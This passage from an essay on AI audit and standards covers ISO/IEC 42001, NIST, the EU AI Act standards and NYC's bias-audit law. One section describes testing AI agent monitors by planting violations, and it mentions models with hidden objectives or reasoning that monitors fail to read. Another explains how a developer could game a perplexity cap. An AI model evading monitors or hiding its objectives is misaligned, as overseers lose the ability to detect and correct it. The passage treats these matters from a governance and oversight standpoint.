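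Auditors could get firmer results by testing safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests what evaluators working inside a company could examine, including its live monitoring, the settings of the classifiers that screen AI agents' activity, and samples of flagged activity. They could also test how reliably monitors catch deception by reading a model's reasoning.

An auditor could test how well a company monitors its AI agents by planting 200 known violations in their activity. If the monitoring caught 180 of them, its detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. The auditor would not need to know the model's objectives. The result would apply only to violations similar to the planted ones, so the auditor should keep them secret and change them every year.

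This approach follows the reasoning of AI control, the field of designing safeguards meant to work even if the model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu regard control as a complement to evidence about the model, because some legal texts concern the model itself. For an annual audit in 2028, however, testing how well safeguards perform seems much more realistic than verifying that a model has no hidden objectives.

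Monitoring may also become less effective over time. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder for people to monitor than that of its earlier models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore proposes that developers regularly publish a few specific indicators so that independent evaluators can follow the trend. If every company calculated these indicators the same way, an auditor could recalculate them and compare companies.

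The 2023 survey of audit tools found that auditors lacked adequate software for gaining access. Even with better software, lawmakers or a board that sets standards for AI auditors would have to decide how many violations to plant and what detection rate counts as a pass. An auditor could then sign a statement that a company's monitoring caught at least 85% of planted violations, but should refuse to sign one that the company's model has no hidden objectives.

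## What do current AI standards ask for?

Auditors need criteria, and standards are the obvious source. Most current AI standards require organisations to run processes and keep documents. They seldom set a result that a system must reach, or name a mechanism that would let an outsider check the evidence. These gaps exist partly because the technology is immature. But the European committee was also late with a standard that needed no new technology, and setting many of the missing limits requires value judgements.

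### Four kinds of requirement

A requirement can tell a firm to run a process, keep a document, reach a measured result or use a specified mechanism. For the loan model, the four might look like this:

| Kind | Example | What an inspector could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Run a process | Review the model for bias before each release | Whether the reviews took place |
| Keep a document | Keep a report of each review for five years | Whether the reports exist and cover the right points |
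| Reach a measured result | Wrongly refuse no more than 3% of creditworthy applicants | Whether the error rate is within the limit |
| Use a specified mechanism | Record every score in a tamper-evident log | Whether the log's proofs are valid |

This sorting is an interpretation, since neither NIST nor the standards bodies classify their requirements this way, and some clauses could reasonably go under two headings. Measurement requirements are the hardest to sort because they can look like requirements for a measured result. A rule that a bank must measure and record its error rate requires only a process and a document until someone sets a limit, because a bank with a terrible error rate could still comply.

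Process requirements are still useful because a competent review can find problems that a standard's drafters did not foresee and that a numerical limit would therefore miss. The same process can also be used for both a credit model and a chatbot, even though no single error rate applies to both.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. An organisation that follows it decides which of its activities its AI management system covers, assigns roles, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation decides which it needs and justifies its choices in a statement of applicability.

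Almost all of these requirements concern processes and documents. Even the more technical controls leave the technical decisions to the organisation. For example, the organisation decides at which stages of a system's life to keep event logs, though it must keep them while the system is in use. It also sets its own testing criteria, so two certified lenders could accept very different error rates.

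An outside body examines documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records before awarding a certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certification bodies. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists it among the major published AI standards. The standard supplements the general rules for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 17021-1, on matters such as what auditors must know about AI. This should make certificates from different bodies more comparable, but the audits still assess the organisation and don't test its models.

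If the supplier of the loan model earns a certificate in January and releases a new version in March, the certificate remains valid even though the auditors never saw the new version. It gives the bank some reason to expect that the supplier assessed the new version's risks and kept a report. It does not show whether the assessment was right, how often the model makes mistakes, or which version scored the applicant. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, certified firms may not imply that the certificate covers a product.

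The bank would learn more by asking for two other documents. The scope statement would show whether the certificate covers the department that builds the credit model. The statement of applicability would show whether the supplier had left out a relevant control.

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it asked for a separate quality-management standard partly because ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act use "risk" in fundamentally different senses. ISO's management standards relate risk to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act relates it to harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The difference matters in the loan case because a wrongful refusal loses the bank only a little interest but could leave the applicant without a home.

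### NIST's framework and newer projects

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023, lists 72 outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Twenty-two of them concern measurement, but the framework sets no pass marks, so these outcomes require organisations to run a process and keep a record. The framework also "does not prescribe risk tolerance". One outcome is that organisations document the risks they will not or cannot measure.

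That last request is useful because if the bank writes down that it cannot measure how well loan officers catch the model's mistakes, a regulator knows where to look. But a bank could follow the whole framework and still set no limit on wrongful refusals. This is hard to avoid in voluntary guidance meant for every industry.

In 2025, NIST began a pilot project on "zero drafts", early texts that it prepares with public input and then offers to standards organisations. The first topics included documentation for models and datasets, and methods for testing and evaluation. The documentation work would mostly add requirements to keep documents, though a common format would make those documents easier to compare. The testing work could help standards set requirements for measured results, because a limit on errors is of little use unless everyone calculates errors the same way. A zero draft gives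 a standards committee a text to start from, but the members still have to agree on the final version.

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in early 2026, is a programme of work, so it contains no requirements. When the initiative launched, NIST planned to support industry-led standards and open protocols for AI agents, as well as research on their security and identity. If this work produces a common way to identify an agent and the firm behind it, a buyer could require that mechanism by name.

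### The EU code for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have no harmonised European standard to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested one. The Commission instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which it presents as comparable to a harmonised standard. However, following the code does not give developers the presumption of conformity.

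The code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, relies mainly on processes and documents. Commitment 8 is typical. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), it requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must describe the allocation in its safety framework, give the people who hold these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

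An outsider can check whether the framework names someone for each responsibility, but would find it much harder to check whether the culture is healthy. The European Commission published this analysis, with a detailed checklist, 15 months after the code because providers needed to know how to interpret the commitment. The unclear wording did not result from missing technology, since assigning responsibilities requires only an organisation chart.

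The code also requires evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but each signatory sets its own criteria for an acceptable risk. Its security appendix comes closer to naming mechanisms. To protect unreleased model weights from theft, it calls for strong encryption and, where appropriate, for attested trusted execution environments while the weights are in use. The same hardware could give a regulator signed evidence of which model ran, but the appendix calls for it only as a security measure.

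### The European standards for high-risk AI

The European standards work mainly covers high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in summer 2026, postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Guides that still give August 2026 for high-risk systems are out of date.

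JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, had published 18 documents by July 2026 and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité. Only one of the 18 has completed the process for supporting the AI Act.

| Standard | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July, cited in the Official Journal in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, public enquiry from May |
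| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, public enquiry from May |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, public enquiry from May |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Transparency and human oversight | Draft |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias and dataset quality | Draft |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Draft |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the quality-management standard as the first in support of the Act. The presumption of conformity followed on 14 October, when the Commission's decision took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The supplier of the loan model can now rely on EN 18286 to show that it manages quality as the Act requires, but it has no cited standard for the model's accuracy, logs or resistance to attack.

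EN 18286 is a process standard. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, it translates legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". An inspector can verify the supplier's testing process without learning whether the model's error rate is acceptable.

The draft risk-management standard may leave providers to decide how much risk is acceptable. It would require them to identify hazards, estimate the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, control those risks, monitor the results and set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. But the standard itself "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to the summary of its scope in DIN's *AI Risk Management*. A lender could therefore decide that wrongly refusing 8% of creditworthy applicants is acceptable, and the standard would contain no limit to compare that figure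 with.

The cybersecurity draft covers organisational and technical solutions, including measures to prevent and detect attacks "where appropriate". This part of the draft's scope closely follows the Act's wording. The detailed requirements may be more specific. A security standard is a natural place to name mechanisms because engineers already agree on many of them.

The Commission wants more specific standards. Its checklist for assessing them calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. It also favours requirements on a product's design and properties over requirements on the provider's competence or resources (the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman). The Act makes this difficult because it explicitly requires providers to have quality-management and risk-management systems. Standards for these systems have to describe processes, however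 good the available technology is.

### Why the standards are late

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, 23 months later. The average European standard takes six years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The committee also had to start before the law was final, since the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal only in July 2024. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and moved the deadline to August, which the committee also missed.

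Work on some standards began even later. DIN gives 9 April 2024 as the start of the risk-management project, about a year before the original deadline. EN 18286 came out 38 months after the request, which was well over a year late by the Commission's timetable but quick for a European standard.

The quality-management standard also suggests that missing mechanisms don't explain the whole delay. It missed both deadlines, by 15 and 11 months, even though it requires no cryptography, special hardware or new methods of measurement, and its drafters could learn from ISO/IEC 42001. It did finish before the more technical standards, which suggests that technical difficulty added to the delay, though the committee may simply have given it priority.

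*What happened*, an earlier account of the delay by adamleonsmith, lists three causes. First, the work was complex and the standards organisations had limited resources. Second, the committee was one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation, so consensus took time. Third, some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work. Only the third cause has much to do with missing mechanisms, and even there the committee may have lacked an agreed text rather than a technology.

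The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The main problems it found were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. A lack of detail could well reflect a lack of agreed tests. The other problems concern coordination between working groups, and better measurement tools would not have solved them.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that they can skip the usual formal vote on a draft if national members approve it at the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. When they skip the vote, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, so firms could have to work with a first version with known faults. The law firm CMS reports that critics also object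 to having a smaller group draft the standards, which they think weakens the principle of consensus.

EN 18286 went from public enquiry to citation in about a year. At the same pace, the risk-management standard would be cited around May 2027, seven months before the duties for credit scoring begin. A further delay could easily use up that margin. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the Omnibus for making mostly cosmetic changes and only giving people more time, but the standards committee needed more time.

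### Why the standards are vague

The lack of technical mechanisms explains why standards are vague better than it explains why they are late. Nobody can write a reproducible test for the absence of hidden objectives, and there is no settled way to measure whether a loan officer understands a model's score. Work on measurement continues, and Portail Qualité's list of unfinished projects includes evaluation methods for computer vision and language processing, performance measurement for classification, and a series on testing AI. Until these are ready, standards can require testing, but their writers will struggle to specify the tests.

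For other requirements, a mechanism exists, but drafters have not made it mandatory. Hash chains are well understood and need little computation, yet the international logging draft lets each organisation decide how to protect its logs. Drafters may prefer this because firms differ in size and risk, or because they don't want to tie a standard to one technique.

Many numerical limits are missing because people disagree about what is fair. The arithmetic itself can be simple, as it is in American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups, but does not define a disparity. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* explains that federal guidelines supplied the technical details in 1978, including how to compare pass rates and what gap signals a problem. If one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths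 of the highest group's, enforcement agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of discrimination, and the employer can then try to justify it.

Applying the same rule to loans would be easy to do and hard to defend. Suppose 80% of applicants in one group and 60% in another would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, with approval rates of 80% and 60%:

60 / 80 = 0.75

The model would fall below the four-fifths threshold even if it made no mistakes. To pass, a bank would have to approve some applicants who would default or refuse some who would repay. Some people would consider that a fair correction for past disadvantages, while others would call it unfair to the individuals affected. A committee of engineers lacks both the evidence and the authority to settle the question.

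The AI Act contains similar conflicts. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate and to allow human oversight, but Just Security points out that the most accurate system may be the one that people cannot effectively oversee. Better measurement could show how much accuracy a simpler model would lose, but someone would still have to decide how much to give up.

Industry influence could plausibly explain the vagueness, but the evidence for it is weak. Just Security argues that companies in the working groups have incentives to keep specifications loose. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies are overrepresented in JTC 21. The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts, according to a March 2025 questionnaire. It added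 that a small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

These facts make it harder to argue that big companies control the committee by numbers alone. They don't show who wrote the text or who had enough paid time to attend every meeting. Outsiders cannot easily find this out because the committee's online platform records only which national standards body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

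### The Ombudsman's inquiry and the Commission's reform

Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint led to an inquiry by the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. It based its argument on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them.

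In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the group that it was "not responsible for the content" that the standards organisations produce. In February 2026 it gave the Ombudsman a fuller answer, accepting that it must monitor the work in detail and check each standard before citing it. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers. But the Commission argued that drafts, agendas and minutes are not law, and that releasing them would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests.

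The Commission also objected that applying its expert-group rules on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the technical expertise. This is a good reason not to copy those rules in full, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, because engineers can declare their employers and still take part.

In a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), the European Ombudsman welcomed the Commission's answers on monitoring and inclusiveness but was not satisfied on transparency, and asked which legal powers the Commission had to make the standards organisations more open. She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development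 of the standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but she cannot force it to comply.

The Commission had meanwhile proposed a wider reform of European standardisation in October 2026. The Brussels Times reports that the reform would cut the average development time from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines, clarify when it can use common specifications, and allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the recognised standards organisations. The proposal would also add transparency duties and make standards that support EU law free to access. Free access would matter to small firms and campaigners, because DIN, the German standards institute, sells the draft on risk management from €173.40 (DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026)).

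Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal, so it will probably come too late for the first wave of AI standards. Even a four-year process that began in May 2023 would have ended in May 2027, two years after the original deadline. The provision on outside specifications may matter more for accountability. Engineers often develop protocols for signed logs and content credentials in other organisations, and the Commission could use that work without waiting for CEN and CENELEC to repeat it.

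### When providers set the standard

Until the standards exist, companies have to decide what compliance means, which Just Security argues makes them the real standard-setters. A law requires something general, such as accuracy or human oversight, and leaves the details to a standard that hasn't been written. The provider therefore chooses and documents its own tests and limits. When a dispute reaches a court or regulator, that document may be the only detailed account of adequate performance, so the first decisions are likely to refer to it. Other firms can then follow those decisions.

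The article describes a hypothetical government agency that uses AI to look for benefit fraud, with no standard for how many false accusations are acceptable. It compares this with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Parents with immigrant backgrounds suffered disproportionately. According to the article, a published limit on errors would have given outsiders a clear signal to intervene.

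The Dutch case supports only part of the argument. A limit on false accusations would not have protected anyone by itself, because such a limit works only if someone finds out which accusations were false. That requires records, appeals and officials who are willing to listen. A standard could have helped by requiring the agency to check a random sample of flagged families independently.

Companies also have less freedom than the word "standard-setter" suggests. Courts and regulators can reject a provider's interpretation, as Just Security acknowledges. A provider that cannot point to a cited standard also lacks the presumption of conformity and must defend its own choices. A cautious bank might respond to this risk by setting a stricter limit than a committee would have agreed on. The applicant is in a weaker position because the bank can pay for tests and experts to defend its limit, while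 few individuals can afford to challenge it.

A good test for any rule or standard, proposed by Just Security, is whether a regulator can use it to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. A requirement to reach a fixed error rate would pass. The risk-management draft would pass only in part, because it sets out how to manage risk but lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable. Publishing that standard would therefore reduce providers' discretion but not eliminate it.

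The draft would still help the regulator, because providers would have to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. If five suppliers of credit models each set a different limit on wrongful refusals, the regulator could compare the limits and ask the most lenient supplier to justify its choice.

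## How should standards be written while mechanisms are immature?

Standards writers can be precise before every mechanism is ready. Where a mature mechanism exists, such as for tamper-evident logs, they can require it or set a test that it would pass. Where none exists, they can agree on formats, ask for particular kinds of evidence, or limit what firms may claim. Precise wording does not ensure compliance, though. New York City gave employers an exact formula for measuring bias in hiring software, but few published a result.

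### Six ways to write a requirement

A committee writing a standard for the loan model could choose from at least six approaches, and could combine several of them:

| Approach | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe a mechanism | Store every score in a Merkle-tree log | Inspectors can test every firm the same way | It may rule out a better method |
| State a result | An outsider can detect any change to a record | Firms can choose the cheapest method | Somebody needs a test for the result |
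| Require a type of evidence | Supply an independent test report for each version | It works while methods still differ | A poor report may satisfy it |
| Define formats and interfaces | Use the same fields and export command for every log | Different firms' tools work together | A well-formatted record can be false |
| Grade assurance by level | Level 1 is a self-declaration, level 2 an independent test, level 3 a signed hardware report | Riskier uses can face stricter checks | Buyers may mistake a level for quality |
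| Limit claims | After a clean test, state only the error rate it rules out | It works with weak evidence | It produces no new evidence |

Canada's toy safety rules show how well a rule can work when it specifies a result. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, contrast them with the vagueness of AI rules. A doll fails if its fabric, held at a 45-degree angle, catches fire within a second of touching a flame and the fire then spreads 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. The manufacturer can use any fabric that passes, and two laboratories should reach the same verdict. However, someone had to devise the burn test first. A rule that a model must have no hidden objectives would also specify a result, but no laboratory could test whether a model complied.

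The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires aircraft software to meet its safety rules and accepts a detailed industry standard, DO-178C, as one way to show that it does. This is a good model for accountability mechanisms, because a small supplier can follow the standard while a firm with a better method can try to prove that it works.

Computer security has long used assurance levels. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, a higher level means that evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product is more secure. A bank could similarly make the mistake of assuming that a "level 3" credit model is fairer than a lower-level one.

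Limits on claims take little effort and no new technology, so it is surprising that standards writers don't use them more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what they could look like. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the redacted evidence, but they know how much they are taking on trust. A standard could require the same disclosure from every auditor.

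### Standardise early or wait?

The best-known warning against early standards comes from the history of the internet. ISO planned Open Systems Interconnection, a complete architecture for computer networks, before engineers knew what would work in practice. Many governments backed it, but Mueller and Yoo (2025) recount in *Taking Standards Seriously* that it was far too complex and lost out to protocols from the IETF, which judged working versions before approving them.

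Precise AI rules can become outdated within months. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Soon after the veto, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched leading Western models with much less computation, though some analysts disputed the reported costs. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that such thresholds made sense when lawmakers drafted the EU AI Act, because pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90–99% of the computation used in training. Much of a model's ability now comes from later training stages and from synthetic data, which current rules often fail to count.

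Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, go further and argue that writing fixed audit standards is harmful, because inconsistent and outdated documents pile up. They point out that in less than a year, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and gained the ability to interpret images and then to generate them. An auditor who followed a standard written for the first version would have missed most of what the product could do, but the firm could still have met every requirement and advertised its compliance.

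Early standards can also favour large companies, which can afford to send full-time staff to committee meetings. Even reading the standards costs money. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022.

Waiting has drawbacks too. Suppliers have little reason to build tools for producing evidence that no law or customer requires, and in the meantime they certify themselves. Waiting also doesn't prevent lock-in, since one company's product can become the standard by default. Mueller and Yoo cite CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips, which at one point was almost indispensable for advanced AI. If a large cloud provider's private log format became equally common, regulators might have to use that provider's tools to read the evidence.

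The case for waiting is therefore much weaker for some mechanisms than for others. Hash chains and Merkle trees are decades old, so a standard could reasonably require them now. For attestation of model weights, a committee could agree on the fields of a signed report without tying everyone to one vendor's chips. Interpretability evidence is still too immature to use for deciding whether a model passes or fails.

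### Working code, shared tests and review dates

Standards bodies can reduce the risks of acting early by publishing a reference implementation, a free, working program that follows the standard. Writing it shows the drafters whether engineers can build what they describe, and it saves small firms much of the cost of building their own. But if everyone copies the same program, they also copy its mistakes. The IETF guards against this by requiring at least two independent implementations that work together before it gives a specification its highest status.

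A conformance test checks whether a product follows the standard. For a log, the standards body could publish one valid file and several faulty ones, each with an edited entry, a deleted entry, entries in the wrong order or a forged signature. Checking software would have to accept the valid file and reject all the others. Developers could tune their software to pass the published files, so a testing laboratory should keep some faulty files secret.

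Review dates are meant for standards that work at first but later become useless. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, which would have been too slow for a standard based on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge. Understanding AI reports that the best language model scored 43.9% when researchers published MMLU in 2020, and that GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023. The practical maximum is about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A pass mark of 80%, which no language model could reach in 2020, would have been nearly meaningless three years later.

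A standard also needs a rule for what happens if the reviewers miss their deadline. Firms may stop keeping logs if the whole standard lapses, but they may keep using a broken method if it stays in force unchanged. A sensible compromise would be to make the main duty permanent and put the approved methods in an annex that expires unless the committee renews it.

### Rewriting a vague clause

Consider the clause "the system shall keep appropriate logs". A bank could comply by recording that its server started on Monday and stopped on Friday. A lending standard could replace the clause with this one:

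| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Events | The lender shall record every score, refusal, approval and human override, every change of model or threshold, and every logging failure. |
| Format | Each record shall follow the published data format. Records of scores shall include the application number, sequence number, time, hash of the model, input, score, threshold, outcome and reviewer. |
| Integrity check | An outsider shall be able to detect any change made more than one hour after the event. An approved method is a Merkle tree whose tree heads two of three independent witnesses sign at least hourly. |
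| Retention | The lender shall keep each record for six years, or until any dispute about it ends if that is later, and shall then delete it. |
| Access | The lender shall give the regulator any record, with its proofs, within five working days. Applicants shall receive their own records on request. |
| Test procedure | Each year, an assessor chosen by the regulator shall submit 1,000 test applications through the ordinary channel, keep copies of the inputs and results, and request the records. The assessor shall also edit 50 records and delete 50 others in a copy of the log. |
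| Pass condition | All 1,000 records shall exist, match the assessor's copies and have valid proofs. The public checking software shall detect all 100 changes. |

The numbers are only examples, and a regulator would have to decide, for instance, whether six years of storage is worth the risk to applicants' privacy. The clause uses several of the six approaches, since it states a result for integrity, names one approved method of achieving it, fixes a format, and requires a particular kind of test. It also goes well beyond Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which doesn't require any way to detect edits.

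Two assessors who applied this clause to the same lender should reach the same conclusion. But the test requires realistic applications with fictional credit files, so the credit bureau would have to cooperate, and the lender would have to remove the test cases from its statistics afterwards.

A lender could also pass the test with some records missing. If records exist for all 1,000 test applications, the assessor can be 95% confident that the lender fails to record no more than about 0.3% of applications. At a bank that handles 200,000 applications a year, that could be almost 600 people. The bound also assumes that the lender cannot recognise the test applications. Printing the record's number and hash on every decision letter would be an inexpensive improvement. Any applicant could then ask for the record, and a lender that couldn't produce it would have broken the rule.

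Even the improved clause has limits. The lender writes the model's hash into the record itself, so it could record the hash of a different model unless the clause also requires attestation or a cryptographic proof. If the credit file is outdated, the record would be complete and unaltered but wrong. The log would not include customers whom branch staff discouraged from applying, or show whether the loan officer read the file before confirming the refusal. A lender could also keep perfect logs while applying an unfair lending policy.

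### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of a law that specifies the measurement but little else. The city has enforced it since July 2023 on employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

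The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate

If the tool selects 18% of one group and 30% of the most successful group, the ratio is

18 / 30 = 0.6

For tools that produce scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Anyone with the data can repeat this calculation, which is not possible under most AI standards.

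However, the ratio is imprecise when the sample is small. If the 18% comes from nine successful candidates out of 50, the true selection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 31%. Even if the 30% figure were exact, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.33 to just over 1. The ratio also doesn't show whether the rejected candidates were qualified.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has met its duty to publish and can keep using the tool. But that ratio is well below the four-fifths threshold in federal guidelines, so publishing it could help a rejected candidate sue under discrimination law. Employers with poor results therefore have a good reason not to publish.

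For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices telling candidates about a tool from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fit that description, and an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses an exempt tool or uses no tool at all, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

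A New York State Comptroller's audit published in December 2025 suggests that the city did not check compliance with the law thoroughly. The responsible city department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Immature technology caused none of this, since the formula requires only division. A better law would have required employers to register every automated hiring tool, including those they considered exempt, with a short explanation. The city could then have checked the explanations instead of searching for missing web pages. It would also have needed to decide what an employer must do about a bad ratio.

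### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another precise measure, perplexity, this time as a basis for limits on how capable AI models may become. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Researchers average, over many tokens, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This average is the loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

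Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

loss = (0.693 + 1.386 + 2.079) / 3 = 1.386

perplexity = e^1.386 = 4

On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid developers from going below a certain value.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, and he published OpenAI's own figures to start the process. He suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called on AI companies to agree on limits, with safeguards required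 before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The measure covers only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers.

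That omission matters because OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. In Lorica's summary, Kaplan warns that a cap would encourage companies to rely even more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the extra time to find better ways to train models.

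In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among openly released reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the overall trend for the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the best models would otherwise gain 20 points in a year, models under a cap might still gain about 10. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap pushed those companies to focus on other methods.

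Pachocki had acknowledged several of these problems himself. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the four he named:

- Companies' figures are hard to compare.
- Perplexity has little direct connection to tests that tell people what to do.
- It misses advances outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go.

Larsen and colleagues, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still think a cap would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways of slowing development. They also explain how a company could game it. A developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose the model's average loss would normally be 1.5, which is a perplexity of about 4.5. If one token in 100 contains a Z and the model now has a loss of 30 on each of those, then

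loss = 0.99 × 1.5 + 0.01 × 30 = 1.785

Perplexity rises to about 6.0, so the model would appear much weaker while remaining nearly as useful. Larsen and colleagues still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number.

Others defend it as better than counting computation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who prefers it to computation alone because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computation more efficiently.

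A test-method standard could make results comparable across companies, partly by fixing the units. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with a total loss of 500. One splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, so their average losses per token are 2 and 2.5, and their perplexities are about 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead would give both models the same result. The standard would also have to specify the text, require that it be kept secret from developers, and require that an outside tester have access to the model before reinforcement learning.

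Kaplan's case against using perplexity as the only limit is the stronger one, because better units would not solve the problem of reinforcement learning. Perplexity looks much more reasonable as one of several measures, which is what Pachocki proposed. If a company met a perplexity limit by crippling its model's spelling, tests of programming or science would still reveal the model's true ability.

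### Who should supply the missing detail?

People who agree that current standards are vague disagree about who should fix them. The main proposals divide the work differently:

| Proposal | Who sets the goals | Who works out the methods | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private standards | Standards bodies | Standards bodies | Mainly buyers and markets |
| Regulatory markets | Governments | Competing private regulators | Private regulators, which governments license |
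| Audit standards board | Lawmakers and the board | The board | Auditors and whoever requires the audit |
| Enforceable industry standards | Companies, governments and civil society | The same groups | National authorities |

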